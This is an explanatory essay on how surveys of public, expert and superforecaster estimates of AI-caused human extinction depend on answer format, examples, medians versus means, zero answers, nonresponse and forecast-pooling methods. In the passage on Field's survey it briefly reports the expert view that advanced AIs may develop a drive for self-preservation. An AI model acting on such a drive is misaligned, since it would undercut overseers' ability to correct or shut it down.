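The response format also reversed how the public compared with the superforecasters. In percentages, the graduates' median for AI was about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. In the "1 in X" form, it was more than 100,000 times lower. This comparison is unfair, because the superforecasters had answered in percentages, and in September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the new method on them or on the experts. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the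 format would probably have affected both groups less, because experts mostly had views on the subject already and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the superforecasters' median fell only a thousandfold, it would be 1 in 263,000.

### How the median could fall so far

A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but a change that affects half the respondents can move it any distance. In the invented sample of ten people (0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 90), if the six who answered 10% or less all switch to 1 in 10 million and the other four keep their answers, the median falls by a factor of 750,000, from 7.5% to 0.00001%. The mean falls only from 22.7% to 21%.

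The median estimate for AI could have fallen from 2% to 1 in 30 million even if nobody who first answered above 2% changed their estimate. At least half the graduates had said 2% or less. If all of them moved to 1 in 30 million or lower, everyone else could have repeated their earlier estimates in the new form. Karger said that the public changed its beliefs "a lot", which suggests a broader shift, but the medians can't show how broad it was.

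They also don't show whether many respondents still gave high estimates. If 45% of the respondents still gave answers that averaged 10%, the mean would be 4.5%, more than a million times the median. This is plausible, because the means in Greenberg's studies stayed above 10% even where the median was tiny.

A sizeable minority may have kept giving high estimates, so the survey doesn't show that the public "really" puts the risk at 1 in 30 million, or that people stop worrying about extinction once they understand small numbers. An analyst could check this by comparing each person's two answers, or at least by finding the share who said 1 in 10 or more both times.

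### The format or the examples

The answer format and the list of examples both changed between the surveys. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change caused the difference in estimates.

One view is that the gap between 2% and 1 in 30 million came mainly from whether people answered in percentages or odds. People usually see odds for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events that could easily go either way, such as elections. A 0.1% chance of extinction therefore sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" will pick whatever number sounds right in the form they are given.

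Karger tells an anecdote that fits this account. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then settled on about 15%. That is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100. It is also the median of the June 2023 poll, where some respondents may likewise have meant it as a reassuring answer.

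Another commenter expected the examples to matter more, because a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may suggest that the researchers expect an answer of similar size. The institute later partly tested this by removing the rarest examples. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview, several respondents then chose the lowest probability still on the list, so the examples clearly affected their answers. Karger was unsure whether these respondents were badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low.

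Copying cannot fully explain the original result. At least half the graduates answered 1 in 30 million or lower for AI, which is below the example of a newborn's chance of becoming president. But an example can influence people who don't copy it, by showing them that odds of one in several million are an acceptable answer.

The commenters proposed two experiments that would help to settle the matter. One would keep percentages and add the rare examples, with lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%. The other would use "1 in X" with everyday examples, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6), finding a shared birthday among ten people (1 in 9) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Together with the two surveys already done, they would nearly fill this table:

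| Examples shown | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Median 2% for AI | Untested |
| Everyday events only | Untested | Proposed |
| Everyday and very rare events | Proposed | Median 1 in 30 million for AI |

If people who saw examples of rare events but answered in percentages also gave a median in the millionths, the examples alone would be enough to explain the drop. If their median stayed near 2% and the "1 in X" answers fell even with everyday examples, the answer format would explain it. The examples and the format may also reinforce each other, so that neither has much effect alone.

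The "1 in X" form would affect answers even without examples. If people use whole numbers, the only answer above 50% is "1 in 1", or certainty, so someone who thinks the chance is 70% can't express that estimate. Answers can also be arbitrarily small. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million takes only three more zeros, and adding one zero by mistake makes the answer ten times smaller. The form has no equivalent of 0%, so anyone who thinks extinction is impossible has to make up a large number for X.

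Some respondents may read "1 in X" backwards. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers who compare "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" sometimes take the larger number for the larger risk. A very worried respondent who made that mistake would type a huge X and be recorded as an extreme sceptic. The same people answered in both formats, so the data could reveal the mistake if some of those who gave the highest percentages also gave some of the largest Xs. The paper recommends giving statistics in more than one format. A survey could likewise show respondents each answer as both a percentage and "1 in X", and ask whether it was what they meant.

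A third change is that respondents to the second survey had already answered the question once. People who are asked again, this time with a list of rare events, may conclude that their first answer was too high. A comparison group that answered the percentage question both times would show how much difference this makes.

The examples probably explain much of the difference between 2% and 1 in 30 million. Karger's later test shows that they changed some people's estimates, but Greenberg got conflicting medians from a single list of options, which suggests that offering tiny probabilities does not reliably produce tiny medians.

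### Whether the lower answers are better

Karger expected the examples to improve people's answers. Most people seldom deal with probabilities far below 1%, and he suspected that many who give a low figure don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. The examples would give them something to compare against. But the examples might instead pull answers towards arbitrary numbers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Either effect would lower the answers, so we can't tell from the fall alone which was responsible.

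Researchers can check estimates of ordinary risks against records. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million, answering in the "1 in X" form without any examples. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure was around 1 in 50,000, so the example made her answer more accurate, and her first guess had been at least 20 times too low. One person's guess proves little, but people can underestimate rare events as well as overestimate them, so the smaller of two survey medians isn't necessarily more accurate.

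Estimates of the chance of human extinction can't be checked against a past record. Karger hoped to work up to extinction in stages, from the chance of a lightning death this year to the chance of one 50 years from now, where past data still help but less. A larger experiment on rare events, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, had found by September 2024 that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. It had only a few hundred participants then, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published after mid-2025, still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among the institute's future work. No published experiment appears to have varied the form and the examples separately in questions about extinction from AI.

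### The answers on a logarithmic scale

Most charts of these answers run from 0 to 100%, which crowds the low answers together at the left edge. On a chart 20 centimetres wide, 1% is 2 millimetres from the edge and 0.001% is 0.002 millimetres from it. The low answers can differ by factors of thousands or millions, even though the chart makes them look like broad agreement that the risk is tiny.

A logarithmic scale separates them by giving equal space to equal ratios. Each step to the left divides the probability by ten, so 10% is one step left of certainty, 1% is two, and 1 in a million is six.

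| Answer | Distance from the edge of a 20 cm percentage chart | Tenfold steps below certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 mm | 0.3 |
| 2% | 4 mm | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2 mm | 2 |
| 0.001% | 0.002 mm | 5 |
| 1 in 30 million | 0.000007 mm | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 mm | No position |

The long tail also changes direction on a logarithmic scale. On a percentage scale, a median of 2% has 98 points above it and only two below, so the tail can only point towards high answers. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, the same median is 1.7 steps from the top and the scale has no bottom. Answers of 50% and 100% are about a third of a step apart, while sceptics' answers can be any number of steps apart.

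The individual forecasts from the tournament itself vary widely. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed them as yearly risks. When converted back to total risks by 2100, the middle 90% of the nonzero forecasts for AI run from about 1 in a million to 37%, and the full range is from about 1 in 100 billion to about 92%.

Of the 163 tournament forecasts for AI, seven were exactly 0. A logarithmic chart cannot show these, because repeatedly dividing a positive probability by ten never gives 0. Grilo left them out on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposed that the forecasters had meant an astronomically low risk.

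Leaving out seven of 163 answers does little harm, but lay samples contain many more zeros. In the 2018 survey, a third of people typed 0 for extinction within 50 years, and the median was 1%. Leaving out those zeros would move the median to the answer two thirds of the way up the original list, which was above 1%. The chart would then make the sample look more worried than it was.

An analyst can instead replace each zero with a very small number, but the choice of number affects how the distribution looks. If the number is 1 in a quadrillion, a column appears 13 tenfold steps below 1%, and a reader may think a group of respondents gave that precise estimate. The choice can also determine measures of spread. Suppose more than a quarter of respondents answer 0 and the upper quartile is 10%. The lower quartile is then the replacement number, so the interquartile range is 14 steps if that number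 is 1 in a quadrillion, but eight if it is 1 in a billion.

This may explain why the public's answers to the tournament questions had an unusually wide interquartile range for AI, but not an unusually large standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale. The interquartile range included the zeros, using stand-in values, while the standard deviation left them out, so a large group of zeros would widen the range without affecting the standard deviation. The public's spread was also about the same for 2030, 2050 and 2100, although the median rose 2,000-fold from 2030 to 2100.

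A logarithmic chart can avoid stand-ins for zero by showing the zeros as a separate bar, with a gap between it and the rest of the scale. Logarithmic charts also show differences among low estimates that percentage charts hide, but some of those differences may not reflect real disagreement. If Karger is right that people often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, much of the left tail depends on how many zeros people happened to type. For example, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion are as far apart on the chart as 0.1% and 100%, though a lay respondent may mean the same thing by the first two.

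### Short-range accuracy and estimates of extinction

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, on subjects such as AI test scores, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute could then compare people's estimates of extinction with the accuracy of their short-range forecasts. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that members of the public who forecast more accurately tended to give lower estimates of extinction from every source. Among tournament participants, accuracy was not clearly related to beliefs about long-term risk.

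The finding suggests that some of the public's high answers come from people who handle probabilities badly. A respondent who types 50 whenever she is unsure, or who answers at random, will do poorly on the short-range questions and will also give a far higher chance of extinction than someone with no particular reason to expect it should. This would fit the lower estimates that Coleman and colleagues found after a short lesson on probability. The survey result does not by itself show that better-informed people worry less or that their lower numbers deserve more trust.

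It is much weaker evidence about who is right. The public as a whole scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, at about the third percentile. The best forecasters in that group may have done little more than pay attention and understand percentages. Among people who all do both, as the tournament's participants presumably did, the relation disappears.

Effort could also explain part of the gap. Karger described a separate experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast near-term events. The researchers paid a third of them for accurate forecasts, paid another third for predicting what superforecasters would say, and offered the rest no reward for accuracy. The last group did worse than the other two. Tournament participants had money at stake and months to think, and they could read one another's arguments.

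The choice of questions may explain some of the link between accurate forecasting and low estimates of extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many of the settled questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a simple rule that predicted no change beat most individual forecasters. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so when an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25. Someone who gives a low probability to every alarming or unusual event will score well on such questions and will also give a low probability of extinction, whether or not they know anything about AI.

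Questions about events that did happen would be more informative, because low answers to them make a forecaster less accurate. For example, the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. If the members of the public who did best on such questions also gave lower estimates of extinction, a general habit of answering low could not explain it.

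## How experts' own answers are distributed

Writers who compare the public with experts often use an expert median of 5%, from a survey of people who publish AI research. The researchers' answers are distributed much like the public's. Many are close to zero, they cluster at round numbers, and a minority of high answers pulls the mean far above the median.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in 2025.

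Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent randomly received one of three versions of the question. The general version was about future AI advances causing this outcome at any time. The control version was about this outcome resulting from human inability to control future AI systems. The 100-year version added a time limit to the general one.

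| Version | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 19 points | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 29 points | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 points | 41% |

In the general version, the mean is 11 points above the median, the same gap as in the June 2023 poll of the American public.

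The interquartile ranges suggest the probable quartiles, because people favour round numbers. A range of 19 points fits quartiles of 1% and 20%, and a range of 29 points fits 1% and 30%. If so, a quarter of the researchers who answered the general version put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. The lower half then averaged at most 3%, so the upper half must have averaged between 29% and 32%. The overall mean of 16.2% is far from both averages.

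The 100-year version of the question had an interquartile range of 19.9 percentage points, which is consistent with quartiles of 0.1% and 20%. So adding the 100-year limit may have reduced the lower quartile from 1% to 0.1% without changing the median.

### How many researchers answer zero

Grace and colleagues report how many people gave answers above certain levels, but not how many answered exactly 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50. Anyone could count these from the anonymised answers they have released.

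A different question in the 2022 survey asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to *Expert survey on AI risk* (2024), 25% of respondents gave the worst outcome exactly 0. That is nearly twice the 13% of American adults estimated to answer 0 in June 2023. But the formats differ, and having to make five numbers add up to 100 gives people an extra reason to leave one at 0.

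AI Impacts has published answers to the five-outcome question from three surveys. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the shares at 50% or more:

| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | Not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share answering 0 | Not given | 25% | At most 36% |
| Share answering 10% or more | Not given | 48% | 38% |
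| Share answering 50% or more | 3% | 9% | Not given |

(The 36% is an upper limit because 64% of the 2023 respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome.)

In 2022, the mean answer was 14%, and at least 4.5 percentage points of that came from the 9% of researchers who answered 50% or more. The share of researchers in that group had tripled in six years, while the median had stayed the same.

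### Why the median is 5 or 10

Few researchers seem to choose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median depends mainly on whether half of them say 10% or more. In the general version 47% did, so the median was 5%. In the control version 51.4% did, so the median was 10%.

(Both versions of the paper say at one point that these people gave "greater than" a 10% chance, and elsewhere that they gave at least 10%. The second must be right. If 51.4% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% as well.)

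About 340 of the 661 people who answered the control version said 10% or more. If ten of them had said 5% instead, the median would have been 5%. Even if researchers' views stayed the same, a new sample of that size would have about a one-in-four chance of producing a median of 5%.

The wording probably had some effect, since the mean was 3.2 points higher in the control version, more than chance would easily explain. But the mean was only a fifth higher, so the doubling in the medians exaggerates the effect.

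Researchers asked about losing control of AI gave a higher probability than those asked about AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Nobody answered both versions, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any individual's answers. Separate samples of the public were inconsistent in a similar way, giving extinction from AI a higher average probability than extinction from any cause.

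Whether the median rises from 5% to 10% or stays at 5% is therefore weak evidence of whether researchers have changed their minds. On the five-outcome question, the share answering 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. If about a dozen more of the 559 people who answered in 2022 had said 10%, that year's median would have been 10%, and newspapers could have reported the drop to 5% in 2023 as a halving of researchers' fears.

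The same caution applies to comparisons between groups. In 2023, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, while those who had studied in North America and Europe had a median of 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. A median of 9% is rare in data like these and suggests that the group was split almost evenly between people who said 10% or more and people who said less.

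Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by other researchers that used the same five outcomes and found a lower figure. The median for "extremely bad" was 2% among 524 authors from two of the same conferences. This does not necessarily mean that opinion was very different in 2019, because so many answers are 0%, 1% or 5%.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon".

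### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction alone, by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the medians for extinction from AI, with 95% intervals that show how far each median might have moved with a different draw of participants:

| Group | Median | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29) | 3% | 0.49–10% | 20 |
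| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% | 4 |
| General existential risk experts (15) | 4.75% | 1.9–14% | 7 |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% | 7.5 |

These intervals come from a statistical method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new group of the same size from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and calculates its median. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of these medians.

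The AI experts' median of 3% is the fifteenth of only 29 ranked answers, and a similar group could easily have produced 1% or 8%. The experts probably do differ from the superforecasters, because the two groups' intervals barely overlap, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Some of the interval limits are exactly 1% and 10%, which suggests that practised forecasters use round numbers too.

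The individual answers are much further apart than the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. The AI experts agreed more, and apart from two far lower answers, theirs were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, a thousandfold range. The 15 general existential risk experts' answers differed by a factor of only 10 to 100.

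For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers covered about ten steps. Their median was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters', so the size of the disagreement depends on the date.

Participants may also have influenced one another's estimates or taken them from the same source. The organisers' background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. An expert with no firm figure could reasonably have settled near that number. If some did, the medians of 3% and 4.75% are less independent of the AI Impacts surveys than they seem.

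### Are there two camps?

If experts fall into two camps of similar size, their median estimate can be badly misleading. It can jump from one camp to the other when a few people change sides, as it probably did between Greenberg's samples of the public.

Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that AI experts hold two distinct views of the world. Field surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, most of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that talk of catastrophe is overstated, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical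 researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

On average, academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.27 and 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5), while safety researchers disagreed strongly (1.57). But there were very few safety researchers, apparently just seven, since their published averages are all multiples of one seventh. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

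Field's clusters group correlated statements, not people. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a line from "tool" to "agent", with many in the middle.

The spread of answers rules out an even split between the two ends of the scale. Across all respondents, the standard deviation for "overstated" was 1.19. It would be about 2 if half the experts had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, and 1.41 if their answers had been spread evenly over all five options. The experts could still have formed two moderate camps, at 2 and 4.

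Field did not ask for probabilities, but the AI Impacts data allow a rough check on whether researchers fall into two camps. If the camps were at about 1% and 20%, few answers would fall between them. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 58% of researchers answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more, so 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%, presumably most of them exactly 5%. Some of them may have chosen 5% as a vague small number, but researchers' probabilities still look more like a wide spread with a long right tail than two separate groups. Field's results are better evidence of why researchers at either end disagree than of how many are at each end.

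### Who took part

Only 15% of the researchers who received an invitation to the 2023 survey answered it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several critics who suspect that those who didn't answer think differently. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard, and objected that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

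AI Impacts argues that its invitation gave worried people no special reason to take part, because it mentioned only the future of AI progress and offered $50. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

There is good evidence that activists did not produce this result. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was of particular interest to them. Even if all of them gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 5% or more, about 53% of the other respondents would have done so too, so the median among those others would still be 5%.

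They are less reassuring about the 85% who did not answer. If 48% of those people would have given 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for all the researchers would have been below 5%. That ten-point difference could arise just from people who find the subject silly being slightly more likely to delete the email.

A little evidence supports Mitchell's suspicion about junior people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Their answers were no lower than other respondents'. But among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, only 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% or greater chance, so the group's median was below 5%. AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect, which is fair for the distribution as a whole but not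 quite for the median.

Who is invited can matter far more. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a later survey in which three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from very advanced AI. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional with views common in the AI safety community. The tournament's expert sample may have been skewed in a similar way, though less so, since 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

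### What the questions measured

A researcher who gives 5% to "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" may put the chance of extinction alone at 4% or nearly zero, but it can't be above 5%, because extinction is part of the combined event. The researchers' median for extinction alone therefore can't exceed their 5% median for the combined event.

AI Impacts warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. It worded the question broadly to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived, and some respondents wrote that they had disasters other than extinction in mind.

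Critics also say that the questions encourage high estimates. Dietterich objected to asking people to assume that machines will surpass humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. His objection applies to the five-outcome question, but not to the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which do not require that assumption.

More generally, people who answer in percentages may type 5 when they mean something tiny, as the public's drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million suggests. AI Impacts answers that someone who meant a tiny chance would type 0 or 1. It also asks what all the answers of 10 and 50 would mean if 5 meant less than 1, and notes that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

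The argument about 0 and 1 is persuasive for people who have a tiny number in mind, but weaker for people with no number in mind, who may pick 5 because it sounds small without sounding dismissive. The evidence about people who have thought more may also be inconsistent. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but another table lists their median for the same outcome as 5%. If both figures describe the same people, one figure must be wrong.

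The survey allows a better test, because almost everyone answered both the five-outcome question and one of the three extinction questions. In 2023 the mean was 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes, and between 14.4% and 19.4% when they gave a single probability. If anything, the five-outcome question should have produced higher answers, since it assumed that very advanced AI would exist and its worst category was at least as broad as the outcomes in the extinction questions. Asking for a single number therefore seems to raise the mean, though it left two of the three medians at 5%. The effect was smaller in 2022, when the mean was 14% for the five-outcome question and 15.7% for the general version of the extinction question.

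Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. The median respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. Experts on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing. However, the panel's first three waves concentrated on AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact.

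AI Impacts agrees that the researchers' numbers are rough guesses and that nobody should act on the exact figures. It defends the survey on the grounds that many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and a survey could test that. The answers show that this assumption was wrong, because only an enormous bias could have produced so many sizeable probabilities if the researchers had all thought the risk negligible. They are much weaker evidence of whether the typical researcher's estimate is 2%, 5% or 10%.

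## Which public figure can stand beside an expert median

In June 2023 the American public's mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%, which is 5.2 times the AI researchers' median of 5%. The ratio falls to 3 when both figures are medians (15% and 5%) and to 1.6 when both are means (26% and 16.2%). If the public's median is compared with the researchers' mean, the public's estimate is slightly lower (15% and 16.2%).

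The researchers' survey had three versions of its question, so a writer also has three expert figures to choose from:

| Figures compared | General version | Losing control of AI | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mean ÷ researchers' median | 5.2 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Public median ÷ researchers' median | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Public mean ÷ researchers' mean | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Public median ÷ researchers' mean | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

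The same two surveys can therefore support ratios from 0.8 to 5.2. Some of that variation comes from dividing the figures instead of subtracting them. In the general version, the medians differ by 10 percentage points and the means by 9.8, so the two matched comparisons give almost the same gap.

Even the matched ratios compare different events. The public estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while the researchers, in the general version, estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment with no deadline. If the researchers answered consistently, their figures for extinction alone by 2100 would be the same or lower, so the ratios for that event are probably higher than 3 and 1.6.

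Comparing medians doesn't settle whether the public or experts give the higher estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's median for extinction from AI was 2%, below the AI experts' 3% and above the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts' median had a 95% interval of 0.49–10%, so another group of experts could easily have had a lower median than the public.

In its June 2023 report, Rethink Priorities concluded that whether the public agrees with the people who worry about AI depends on which of those people one compares it with. The report cited individual estimates of 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% from the philosopher William MacAskill and more than 90% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

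### The middle person and the average belief

Suppose the ten people in the invented sample (0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 90) each give a prevention fund one dollar for every percentage point of risk they see. The fund raises $227, which is ten times the mean. If they instead vote on a contribution that everyone must pay, any proposal above $10 gets at most four supporters, so the outcome depends on the people in the middle, whose estimates determine the median.

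The median has a practical advantage for comparisons with experts because it doesn't depend on whether 0 means "impossible" or "one in a million", or on whether the most worried person says 90 or 99. The same people are also in the middle whether the analyst works in percentages, odds or logarithms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses the median for a related purpose, to combine the forecasts of four AI models on a public dashboard. Their forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The mean must have been about 5.3%, so using the median instead made little difference in that case.

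The choice of statistic matters much more when answers are skewed and cluster on round numbers. The median doesn't reflect how high the answers in the upper half are, and it can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. A jump in either median changes the ratio between them. In the version of the question about losing control, ten researchers' answers determined whether their group's median was 5% or 10%, and so whether the public figure was 3 times or 1.5 times the researchers'.

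The mean depends on how strongly people believe something. If all respondents mean their numbers literally, the mean is the average belief in the population. It also keeps probabilities consistent with one another. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows this with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean for each event is one third, and the three means add up to 100%.

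According to the same post, averaging probabilities is the right way to form a belief when one of several experts has all the relevant information and nobody can tell which one. It is hard to see the public that way on extinction from AI, because nobody supposes that one of the 2,407 respondents to the June 2023 poll knew the answer and the rest knew nothing.

A commenter on the post gives an example of how the mean can fail. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, a million times what nine of the ten believe. The post's supporters reply with an example in which ten people give the same estimates for the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. In this case the tenth person is right, because they have looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the virus that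 causes COVID-19.

So the numbers alone can't show whether a minority of high answers should influence the mean as much as it does. Some people answer 50 when they have no idea, average estimates were much lower when people were given a short lesson in probability, and the members of the public who forecast best in the tournament tended to give lower estimates of extinction. These findings are a reason to distrust the public mean as a forecast, but a weaker reason to distrust it as a measure of how much concern people express.

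### Leaving out the extremes

A trimmed mean is meant to keep some of the mean's sensitivity without letting the most extreme answers dominate. To trim the invented sample by 10%, the analyst drops one 0 and the 90, which leaves a total of 137 and a mean of 17.1. Further trimming moves the result steadily towards the median:

| Share dropped at each end | Answers left | Mean of what is left |
|---|---|---|
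| None | All ten | 22.7 |
| 10% | 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 | 17.1 |
| 20% | 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 14.5 |
| 30% | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 9.0 |
| 40% | 5, 10 | 7.5 |

The data don't determine how much to trim, so an analyst can choose an amount that gives almost any result between 7.5 and 22.7. Trimming both ends equally also lowers the mean when a few answers are very high, because the lowest answers differ from their neighbours by a point or less and removing them does little to offset the loss of the high ones.

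Trimming the highest and lowest tenths of answers would probably have changed the mean in the June 2023 poll only a little. If the top tenth of adults averaged 90%, they contributed 9 of the mean's 26 percentage points. The bottom tenth contributed nothing, since 13% of adults would answer 0. The remaining 80% would then average 17 divided by 0.8, or about 21%. A trimmed mean also keeps the answers of 50%, whose meaning is the most doubtful.

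### Averaging the odds

People who combine forecasts for a living often use the geometric mean of odds. Each probability *p* becomes odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The analyst multiplies the odds of all *n* people together, takes the *n*th root to get the pooled odds *G*, and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled probability = *G*/(1 + *G*)

For two answers of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds, *G*, is about 0.034, which gives a pooled probability of 3.2%. The ordinary mean of the two answers is 5.5%.

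This method is attractive because it gives weight to very low probabilities. The ordinary mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and so is the mean of 10% and one in a trillion, although the second pair includes a far more confident forecaster. If that confidence rests on good evidence, the ordinary mean discards it. Working with odds also gives consistent results when new evidence arrives. If the evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too.

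*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log odds, but several commenters defend the method with results. They report that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, both the average of the log odds and the median have done better than the ordinary mean. One commenter simulated experts who each see the evidence at a random moment before an event. Those who see it late know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a method that gives extreme answers more influence does better.

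Some statisticians think that any simple average of probabilities is not extreme enough. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal because it does not pool the forecasters' information. In an example from the LessWrong post, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, so together they have 9 to 1 against. The right probability is therefore 10%, but every kind of average gives 25%.

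The usual remedy is to "extremize", or push the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that when forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push is more likely to improve one common type of average than to worsen it. The size of the push is harder to justify. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites several studies in which extremizing helped, including one on international events, but calls the techniques ad hoc.

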